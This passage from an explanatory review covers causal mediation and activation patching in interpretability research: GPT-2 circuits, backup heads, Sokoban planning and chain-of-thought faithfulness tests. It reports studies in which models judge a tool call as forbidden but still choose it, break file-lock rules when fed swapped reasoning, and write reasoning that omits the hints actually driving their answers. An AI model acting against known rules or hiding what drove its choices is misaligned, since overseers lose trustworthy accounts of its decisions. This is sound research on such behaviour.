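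Interaction is rarer in some of the artificial networks researchers use to test their methods. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into a transformer whose workings are known in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such networks. A method could therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail on a trained model.

### Heads that change rank

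The indirect-object task asks a model to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gets roughly 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

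Some of these heads detect that a name has appeared before and pass this information to "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the repeated name. "Name movers" then copy the other name to the output, while "negative name movers" push the output towards the wrong name.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched every head in 1,000 pairs of prompts, in which the reference prompt had different names and no repeated one. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. These six heads show how much the direction of patching can matter (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero):

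| Head | Class | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token detector | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L5H5 | Induction (helps to detect repeats) | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

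Patching L9H9's value from the ordinary prompt into the reference prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than patching any other head. Replacing L9H9's value in the ordinary prompt lowers the difference by only 0.294, which ranks 12th among the heads. L9H6 is the second most helpful of the 144 heads by the pure indirect effect but the third most harmful by the total indirect effect.

Ranking by the pure indirect effect has the opposite weakness and can miss heads that belong to the circuit. All nine of the circuit's heads that help to detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by total indirect effect. Only one of them, L5H5, is in the top 26 by pure indirect effect, in 19th place. These heads do little unless other parts of the circuit are also responding to the ordinary prompt.

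Close agreement between the rankings also doesn't show that both are right. When the two prompts differ only in that the names are swapped, both repeat a name, so patching can't reveal much about the heads that detect repetition. In that version of the experiment, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by total indirect effect, not even L5H5, which otherwise ranks second.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this property deliberately. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where [N] is a number, and the next word was a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head L5H6 lowered this to 82.5%, but substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. They suggest that L5H6 helps the model recognise that a number is present, whatever its value. Patching from another number does not measure that role, which is useful for finding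 only the heads that respond to the value.

### When a group differs from its members

Researchers usually score heads one at a time and then treat the best ones as a group, but heads can also interact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a group into the new run equals the sum of the members' individual total indirect effects plus a further term, missing from the individual scores, for every subset of two or more members.

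In the indirect-object circuit, for example, replacing all 144 of the model's heads with their reference values lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowers it by more, 4.75. The same was true in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain it.

The other 118 heads are responsible. They have no single contribution, because their effect depends on what the circuit is doing. If the circuit is intact, replacing these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they were helping the model. If the circuit has already been replaced, replacing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name.

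Researchers often test a circuit by replacing all activations outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. A circuit can pass this test because the heads outside it have little effect on the behaviour, or because their effects happen to cancel.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found part of their circuit only by removing several heads together. After they removed the name movers, other heads had a larger effect on the answer. They selected eight of these as "backup name movers" and described four of them as behaving much like ordinary name movers. Those four rank between 4th and 12th in the model by pure indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect.

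Later measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that a negative interaction does not reliably identify a backup. All four of these heads have negative interactions, but three of them have practically the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. L10H2 is a clearer backup because its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed, yet its interaction is close to zero.

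Whole layers can also compensate for each other. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. They also found late feedforward layers that lower the score of the most likely next word. Removing a component that raises this score might therefore also cause these layers to lower it less.

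Self-repair makes a small total indirect effect hard to interpret. Suppose the lava agent has a spare danger signal that switches on only when the main one is low. Patching a low value into the main signal then activates the spare, and the score hardly changes. This is an accurate result for what would happen if someone disabled the main signal, but the main signal may still have contributed to the score in the original run.

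### Causes that a single patch misses

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these findings to an old problem in philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both hit at the same moment, a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have hit a moment later, the case is called preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

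According to Mueller, removing one component at a time finds the main cause in a case of preemption but misses the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup restores the whole effect, removing the main cause makes no difference either, just as the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw. L9H9 is in between, since removing it leaves a small effect of 0.294.

Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component's activity where it normally occurs and inserting it where it doesn't. An effect that is missing in one direction can appear in the other, as with the lava agent's "or" and "and" rules.

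Patching in both directions can still miss a cause. Suppose the agent has three copies of the danger signal, all high with lava and low without it, and turns right when at least two are high. Setting one copy low in the run with lava leaves two high, so the agent still turns. Setting one copy high in the run without lava isn't enough to make it turn. Each copy therefore has a pure and a total indirect effect of zero on the action, although together they may carry all of the lava's influence.

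Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a similar majority vote to explain a limit of their test. A hypothesis that includes only two of the three copies would pass perfectly, because those two always decide the vote. The test shows that the included paths are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the hypothesis includes every path involved.

It is unclear how often real models contain such exact redundancy. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add, so each has some measurable effect alone. Partial redundancy is well established, however, and can reduce a component's measured effect below the threshold for inclusion in a circuit.

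### What the interaction can reveal

Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as information about how a component works, as epidemiologists do when a treatment affects different people differently, and don't recommend trying to eliminate it. In the indirect-object circuit, most name movers and their close backups have a large pure effect and a negative interaction. Heads that detect repetition have almost no pure effect and a positive interaction. The negative name movers have a negative pure effect, which a positive interaction partly offsets.

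The sign of an interaction alone doesn't identify the relationship between heads. Both the repetition detectors and the negative name movers have positive interactions with the S-inhibition heads, but they relate to them in opposite ways. Removing an S-inhibition head makes the repetition detectors matter less, because that head was using their information. Removing it also makes the negative name movers less harmful. Without L8H6, for example, the effect of L10H7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62.

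These interpretations also rely on already knowing the heads' roles from the work of Wang and colleagues. In a less studied network, a negative interaction might come from a backup, from a score that has nearly reached its maximum, or from several unrelated causes, so it would be a good reason to investigate further but not yet an explanation.

Investigating further requires patching combinations of heads, and the number of runs grows quickly because each combination needs its own run for every pair of prompts. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 heads. They form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable. But the 26 heads in the circuit alone have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³.

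One shortcut is a greedy search, which starts with the component that has the largest effect and repeatedly adds whichever one increases the group's effect most. Vig and colleagues found their 10 heads this way. It would fail on the three copies of the danger signal, because every first choice has zero effect. Backups are easier to find, since a researcher can remove the components already found and search again. Grouping heads by their likely role can also reduce the number of combinations, if the groups are right.

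### Opposite effects inside one average

The effects for individual heads in the table are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, so they don't show how much an effect varies between pairs. If the danger signal raised the lava agent's score by 2 in half of all images and lowered it by 2 in the other half, its average effect would be zero, the same as if the agent ignored it. An average of 0.5 could mean an effect of 0.5 in every image, or an effect of 5 in a tenth of images and none in the rest.

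For 22 of the 26 indirect-object heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, each of those heads would have an effect opposite in sign to its average in at least 16% of prompts. The published margins of error are narrow, but they describe how precisely the average is known, not how much the effect varies from one prompt to the next.

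The same problem arises in experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to push it towards some behaviour. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example using a set of questions about gun rights. The average response rose smoothly as the vector grew stronger, but responses to individual questions changed in different ways.

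Researchers can deliberately choose prompts so that some effects cancel out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a study of how a model decides which of two animals is bigger. The model may also favour whichever animal's name is more common, but if half the prompts ask which animal is smaller, this bias cancels out of the average. The average then better measures the model's knowledge about animals, but it is less useful for explaining what determines any one answer.

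A researcher can detect unwanted cancellation by averaging the absolute values of the changes across prompts, so that rises and falls don't offset each other. This loses the direction of the effect, so it helps to plot the individual results as well. For the lava agent, the plot would show two clusters, at 2 and −2, and the researcher could then look for what distinguishes the images in one cluster from those in the other.

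## Internal beliefs and plans as mediators of action

Most people would rather have an agent's choice explained by a belief or plan, such as believing there was lava on the left or planning to walk around it, than by even a correct list of attention heads. Such a state mediates the observation's influence on the action only if changing the observation changes the state (O to M) and changing the state changes the action (M to A). Researchers have tested one or both links in agents that push boxes, cross grids, answer questions and choose software tools.

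### A plan written into a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the board responds to moves. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers in memory for every square, and the network updates this memory three times before each move.

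The observation is the board, and the proposed mediator is a plan. Bush and colleagues defined the plan by two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each is either one of the four directions or "never". Linear probes predicted these values from a square's 32 numbers far better than similar probes did from the raw board. The decoded directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

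A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds, so Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. A linear probe has one vector for each value it can predict, and adding the "never" vector to a square's 32 numbers pushes the decoded plan away from that square. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. Until the agent had taken its first step onto the long route, they also added the vector for the direction of that step. In a second set of levels, the two routes were for a box instead of the agent.

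An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 layouts, and the success rates were:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
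| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence for the link from M to A. The short route was still open and visible, so any influence the board had outside the edited plan was usually too weak to keep the agent on that route. Some of the random vectors must also have worked quite often, though, because their success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five probes. Perhaps just disturbing the numbers for the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it.

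The evidence for the link from O to M is less direct. It consists of the probes and some examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, with no success rate reported. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the plan normally contributes. The added vectors may be larger than any natural change in the plan, and the researchers added the "never" vector at every step, presumably because the network would otherwise have made a new plan from the board.

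### A map that no single layer controls

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a goal square on a grid drawn in text characters. At each step, the model wrote some reasoning and then chose one of four moves. The observation is the text grid, and the mediator is a "cognitive map", the researchers' term for the positions of the agent, goal and walls that a probe decodes.

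At the end of the prompt, a small nonlinear probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of cells on 11 × 11 grids, while a linear probe identified 39.1%. The nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% after the model wrote its reasoning. Over the same interval, another decoder, which predicted the agent's upcoming moves, improved from 41.5% to 66.5% accuracy on the next move.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, and Arghal and colleagues attribute many of these mistakes to a blurry map. They may be right, but more moves were optimal on the real grid (about 87%), so the network seems to have used information that the decoded map lacks. An agent with only four moves, two of which are often equally good, will also match an inaccurate map fairly often by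 chance.

For the intervention, the researchers made pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal stood in a different place. The two grids in a pair had no optimal move in common, and the model chose an optimal move in both. They then patched activations from one run into the other, in both directions, at four sites:

- all the tokens of the grid
- only the tokens of the cells that differed
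- the tokens just before the reasoning, where the probes had decoded the map
- the tokens just after the reasoning, where the probes had also decoded it

None of the 456 patches to layer 7, 15 or 23 alone changed the model's move. Patching all layers together always changed it, although the paper's main text limits this result to the grid tokens and the token immediately before the action. In all 144 control patches between runs that called for the same move, the move stayed the same.

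Information about the grid can bypass such a patch by many routes in a transformer. If a researcher replaces the grid tokens only at layer 15, later tokens have already collected information about the original grid in earlier layers. If the researcher patches the tokens after the reasoning, the model can still attend to the written reasoning. The zero therefore means that, for each site and layer tested, everything outside the patch was enough to produce the original move.

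Those layers may still contribute to the choice. Arghal and colleagues recorded the chosen move, and a patch could have changed that move's score without changing the choice. Several layers could also hold copies of the same information, like the lava agent's three danger signals. Patching every layer at the grid tokens doesn't locate the map either, because it supplies the rest of the network with the other grid.

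Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across layers, and they leave open the causal link between map and action. Patching blocks of two, four or eight neighbouring layers would be a natural next step, since the smallest block that changes the move must lie between one layer and all of them.

### Better choices from a less precise map

A follow-up with the same model, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, added a key and a locked door to the grid. It measures how far a move falls short of the best move given the agent's decoded belief:

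gap = maxₐ E[g(s, a)] − E[g(s, aₜ)]

Here g(s, a) is the estimated value to the agent of the state reached by making move a in state s, aₜ is the move the agent made, and E averages over the states that are possible according to the probe's output. A gap of zero means that no other move has a higher average value under the decoded belief.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced the model to answer without reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. On states outside its training data, the probe's accuracy for the agent's exact location also fell after reasoning, from 34.8% to 13.1%. So the moves fitted the decoded belief better even though the belief was less precise.

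The first of these gaps may be large because the agent's values are badly estimated. The values g come from a model fitted to the agent's own choices, and before reasoning that model predicted only 29.2% of moves correctly on new states, where guessing would give 25%. The most vivid evidence avoids this problem but consists of just three cases, in which the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. The activation edits that Okcu and colleagues tried during reasoning also gave them little control over the move, unlike changes to the written reasoning.

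### Strengthening the answer a model rejected

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested both links using questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might contain the claim that, according to *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, followed by a question about who manufactured it. The model has learned that the answer is Nissan. It writes some reasoning and then gives a final answer, which counts as its action.

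One method measures a belief by how easily the model can put an internal state into words. It copies the state into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in a sentence that introduces a description of x, and checks whether the continuation mentions one of the possible answers, such as Nissan or Fiat. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of internal states, across layers and positions in the reasoning, that produce it. Subtracting the false answer's share from the true answer's gives a number between −1 and 1.

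Changing the prompt changed this number. In Gemma-3-27B, the median was −0.22 when the false claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it came from an encyclopaedia. In Llama-3.3-70B, the corresponding medians were 0.27 and 0.20. Gemma's median was −0.01 when the researchers told it to trust its own knowledge over the user's claims, and −0.49 when they told it to trust the user. These prompt changes are interventions on O, so they support the first link if the measure tracks a belief.

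The score might instead track which word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same internal states, taken just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. One probe identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time. The other identified its final answer 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. But in Qwen3-8B, on a different task and with a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over all of the reasoning so that a passing mention counts for little, but reasoning that keeps returning to Fiat would still raise Fiat's score.

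To test the second link, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues looked for a position in the first half of the reasoning where some internal state produced the rejected answer and none produced the chosen one. They restarted the model from there and, at every tenth token, added twice that state to the activations in the same layer, then rescaled the result to the activations' original length. The difference between the two answers' scores at the moment of answering moved in the intended direction for 66.7% to 85.4% of questions, depending on the model, the task and which answer they strengthened.

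These percentages count any movement in the scores, however small, even if the model's answer stays the same. For example, an edit counts as a success if the model's score for Nissan exceeded its score for Fiat by 4 before the edit and by 3 after it.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues compare the rates with 50%, which may be too low a baseline. They always strengthened the answer that the model had rejected, so any disturbance that merely made the model less confident would narrow the difference and count as a success. Testing random vectors, as in the Sokoban experiment, would have shown how often this happens. The model also kept generating text after the edit began, so it may have written the rejected answer into its reasoning and then been influenced by that text.

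Even if both links hold, they don't establish an indirect effect, because they might hold for different questions, as in the example where the randomised indirect effect was a misleading 0.25. A direct test would record the internal states under the Reddit wording and, for each question, patch them into the run with the encyclopaedia wording.

### A judgment with little hold on the action

A language model can correctly judge that an action breaks the rules and still prefer it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied this in a simulated office where a model receives a task, some facts and a set of tools. The model either labels a proposed tool call ALLOW or BLOCK, or picks its next call. In the main test, the proposed call was feasible but against the rules. Qwen3-32B judged the call correctly but still preferred it in 16 of 60 such scenarios, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B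 in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

The relevant information was still at least partly decodable before the models chose an action, which counts against the explanation that they had lost it by then. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the internal states that precede a judgment and applied it, unchanged, to the states that precede a choice of action. At the best layer for each model, the probe ranked a prohibited case above a permitted one between 75.6% and 87.5% of the time.

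They next looked for directions in activation space that control each output. The judgment direction is the one in which a small change most increases the score for BLOCK relative to ALLOW, averaged over training scenarios. The action direction is the one in which a small change most lowers the score of the prohibited call relative to its alternatives, averaged the same way. When they added each direction at the same position and with the same size, the judgment direction changed the action score only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as the action direction did.

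A model's written judgment can also influence its later action, and the most informative experiment removes that influence. In this experiment, the model states its judgment and then chooses a tool call in one continuous text. Chen and colleagues changed the internal state just before the judgment, but supplied the word BLOCK as the judgment regardless of what the model would have written. This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps the text identical in every condition, so any difference in the later action score must come from the changed internal state by a route that doesn't depend on which word is written.

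In the vocabulary of mediation, the cause here is the internal judgment, the mediator is the written word, and the experiment measures a controlled direct effect with the word fixed at BLOCK. The last three columns show movement away from the prohibited call:

| Model | Shift towards BLOCK | Judgment direction | Random vector | Action direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.173 | 0.0009 | −0.0004 | 0.0435 |
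| Gemma3-27B | 18.729 | −0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.2118 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 6.033 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 0.0944 |

The judgment direction had a large effect on the judgment, but its effect on the action was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random vector in all three models. (The shift towards BLOCK is on a different scale, so it isn't comparable with the other columns.)

The action direction had two advantages in this test. Chen and colleagues derived it from the action score itself and added it later in the text, at the point where the model chooses. They don't show that any vector at the earlier position could have changed the action. If none could, the tiny effects would mostly reflect the position rather than the judgment. This is less worrying because the earlier comparison used the same position for both directions.

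They also tried an edit that needs no estimated direction, pairing each scenario with a version in which the rules permitted the call and swapping the entire internal state before the judgment between the two. With the written word fixed, the action score again barely moved. They then let the model's own judgment determine the word. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the word, and those moved the action score by an average of 0.135 towards the other scenario. The remaining 110 had almost no effect. This suggests that the internal judgment affects the action mainly by changing what the model writes, but the evidence is ten swaps in one model. Only one swap changed the word in Qwen, and none did in Gemma. Writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW into the prompt shifted the action score by 0.10 to 0.15 in all three models.

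### When a decodable state governs action

Each of the four main experiments found a decodable state, but only the Sokoban edits reliably determined what the agent did. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses the term *causal state binding* for a state's control over action. The action should follow the state when someone changes it, and should not change unnecessarily when only irrelevant cues vary. The Sokoban plan does well on the first requirement. The single-layer patches in the grid world failed it, although the 144 control runs met the second.

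It would be tempting to conclude that plans govern action and beliefs don't. Several other differences could explain the results just as well:

- The Sokoban probes learned to predict the agent's own future moves, so it is less surprising that their vectors affect those moves. The map and the safety judgment describe the situation, and the network still has to turn that description into a choice. The action direction in the tool experiment, which also came from the action itself, was effective too.
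- The Sokoban edits covered many squares and continued throughout the level. The single-layer patches and the edits to the safety judgment each happened once, which gave the rest of the network an opportunity to override them.
- A language model can return to its prompt and its own earlier text at every layer. It therefore has many more ways to obtain the original information after someone has edited one copy.

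No experiment changes just one of these factors, so we can only guess at their relative importance. Repeatedly editing the map in the grid world would be an easy way to test the second factor.

The four experiments also differ in which links they test and in what they leave unmeasured:

| Experiment | O to M | M to A | Direct path from O to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Probes and examples | Edits to the plan, compared with random vectors | Unmeasured |
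| Arghal and colleagues | Probes | Patches from a second grid | Sufficient for the move around each single-layer patch; unmeasured around the whole map |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Changes to the prompt | Strengthening the rejected answer, without random vectors | Unmeasured |
| Chen and colleagues | Probes and paired scenarios | Edits and swaps, with the written word fixed or free | Unmeasured; the fixed word isolates a path from the internal judgment to the action |

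To measure the direct path from the board to the agent's moves in Sokoban, a researcher could add a wall across the short route and hold the network's plan at the values recorded before the change. If the agent walked into the wall, the board would have little influence on its moves except through the plan. If the agent avoided the wall, the board must also affect its moves through something the decoded plan leaves out.

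## Written reasoning as a mediator of action

To hold a plan at a recorded value, a researcher needs access to the network's activations and a good guess about which of them contain the plan. When a language model writes down its reasoning, the researcher can instead change the mediator by editing the text.

In the language-model version of the lava agent, the prompt O describes the grid, and the model writes reasoning M, then outputs an action A. The causal graph has arrows from O to M, from M to A, and directly from O to A, because the grid description is still in the prompt when the model chooses its action. The agent might therefore write that there is lava on the left but turn right because of the description in the prompt, in which case it would have turned right whatever it had written.

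The mediator in this graph is only the words. The activations that the model computes as it reads back its text also depend on the grid, and any effect the grid has through them without changing the words belongs to the direct path.

A researcher can get the four scores in the lava table by having the model write reasoning with and without lava in the prompt, then pasting each text under both prompts.

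### Four early tests

The best-known early experiments edited the reasoning without changing the prompt. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, which averaged only four sentences, and interfered with them in four ways:

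- Truncation: they cut the reasoning off after a given sentence and asked for the answer immediately.
- Added mistake: another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there.
- Paraphrase: a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued.
- Filler: they replaced the whole text with rows of dots.

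The effect of truncation depended heavily on the task. Having the full reasoning instead of none changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Adding mistakes to the reasoning produced a similar ranking of tasks. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with filler gave no improvement over answering without reasoning.

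In all four tests, the question stays in the prompt, so the direct path still carries o. Each test measures a difference of the form Y(o, m) − Y(o, m′), where m′ is the altered text. The total indirect effect has the same form, but its m′ is the reasoning the model would write for a different observation. The tests therefore measure the effect of M on A, but not how much changing the question would affect the answer through the text.

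The tests also differ in what they hold fixed. Filler removes the text's content but keeps the extra computation that a longer text allows. Paraphrasing changes only the wording. Truncating the text to nothing shows whether the direct path is sufficient for the same answer. Even if it is, the text may also have been sufficient, as in the "or" rule, where either input alone makes the agent turn right. An added mistake is harder to interpret because the model continues writing and may correct it. The answer then stays the same even though the model relies on its reasoning.

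Written reasoning can influence a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet cutting it short changed more answers than on any other task except algebra. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may already be able to predict the answer confidently without the written reasoning. They also warn that they had no independent way to determine the model's internal reasoning.

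### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Later work revised the filler test and compared it with other measures. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a single "..." because they had found repeated dots less reliable. They also measure how often the answer changes instead of accuracy, which the original test measured.

Zaman and Srivastava applied this version to a popular experiment with hints. A researcher adds a hint to the question, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion that the answer is B, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to B. The reasoning is usually considered unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint, and by that rule at least 80% of it was unfaithful for every model, task and type of hint. Yet when they replaced this supposedly unfaithful reasoning with "...", the answer changed in more than 20% of cases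 in many settings, and in 60% for one small model with one type of hint.

Hints suit mediation analysis because the same question without the hint is an obvious reference observation. Zaman and Srivastava report from such an analysis that written reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, since a hint could affect which facts the model recalls and writes down. A model can also mention the hint even though it would have chosen the hinted answer whatever it wrote.

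They attribute much of the models' failure to mention hints to brevity. When they sampled many texts per question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. This is weak support for any particular text, because a user sees only one sample and the model acts on that one. Sampling more texts made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares.

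### Edits with a known right answer

It is often unclear how editing one sentence of ordinary reasoning should change the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoid this problem with tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate structure. In the grading task, for example, the model marks each rubric item true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum of these marks, so flipping one determines the new grade.

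They first checked whether each model's answer agreed with the structure it had written. They then edited the structure, left the input in the prompt, and checked whether the new answer agreed with the edited version. Averaging their results over the 12 models gives these percentages:

| Task | Structure | Agrees before the edit | Agrees after the edit | Agrees both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
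| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63 | 58 | 46 | 18 |
| Checking claims | Yes-or-no sub-questions | 70 | 55 | 46 | 24 |
| Checking statements against tables | Query | 29 | 48 | 22 | 7 |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of the variables | 46 | 30 | 23 | 24 |

The gap is the share of cases that agree before the edit minus the share that agree both before and after it. Somov and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model appears consistent but ignores interventions. However, ordinary mistakes would also produce part of the gap. If a model applied the rule correctly 80% of the time, independently before and after the edit, it would agree both times in 64% of cases. The gap would then be 16 percentage points, even if the model never bypassed the structure.

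Comparing agreement before and after the edit avoids this problem. Agreement falls by about 15 points for claims and programs and by much less for grading, but rises for tables. The programs provide the clearest evidence of a direct path. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own trace 74% of the time and with the edited trace 17% of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could presumably work out the output from that.

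Ignoring an edit can be sensible. For example, if someone changes the lava agent's notes to say that the left is clear, we would want the agent to look at the grid. The standard prompt didn't tell the models that their work might have been edited. Telling them this, and telling them to trust the edited version, had mixed results. With the strongest wording, the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B agreed both times rose from 52% to 63% for grading but fell from 31% to 21% for claims. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit raised the share for grading to 73%. For claims, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share of cases in which the model agreed both times was 29%.

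The gap mostly fell below 3 points when the model had to pass its structure to a program that applied the rule. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, but they also interpret the same improvement as evidence that models had been bypassing the trace. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the program applies the rule perfectly and never sees the original input, so it can neither misapply the rule nor bypass the trace.

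Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. But corrections were possible only where the model had made a mistake, and those cases may have been harder.

### Reasoning written for another history

Exchanging reasoning between two nearly identical prompts is a cleaner way to measure mediation. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with a file-managing agent that has to move unlocked log files to an archive and must not touch locked ones. The opening message lists which files are locked. Later messages indicate that a file's lock has switched, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to keep track.

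Reasoning before each command reduced how often Qwen3-8B broke the rule. Without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file were violations, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with it. To test whether the action follows the written reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. That file's lock never changed afterward. They had the model write reasoning for each history, then ran the model with each text under both histories. The model always chose its most probable next token, so each history produced only one text.

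The table shows in how many pairs Qwen3-8B moved the file, with the average log-probability of that command in brackets:

| | Reasoning written for the locked version | Reasoning written for the unlocked version |
|---|---|---|
| History in which the file is locked | 0 (−29.3) | 43 (−13.6) |
| History in which the file is unlocked | at most 2 (−21.8) | 45 (−12.1) |

When given reasoning from the unlocked version, the model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with 4 of 114 with no reasoning. With the reasoning fixed, changing the history changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. Nearly all of the lock's effect on the choice itself passes through the text. Results were similar for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs with swapped reasoning and in 9 with none.

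The log-probabilities show a larger role for the history. With the locked history as the reference, the total effect of unlocking the file is 29.3 − 12.1 = 17.2. The pure indirect effect is 29.3 − 13.6 = 15.7, or 91% of the total, while the total indirect effect is 21.8 − 12.1 = 9.7, or 56%. They differ because changing the history has a larger effect when the reasoning treats the file as locked (7.5) than when it treats the file as unlocked (1.5). The larger change has almost no practical importance here, since a command with a log-probability of −21.8 is still extremely unlikely. But it shows that the history can affect the action without passing through the reasoning, and this direct effect might change the action in a closer decision.

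Other tests suggest that the action follows the conclusion or plan in the written reasoning more than the stated fact. Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. This changed whether the model moved the file in only one pair. One edited text described a file as unlocked but still said not to touch it, and the model left it alone.

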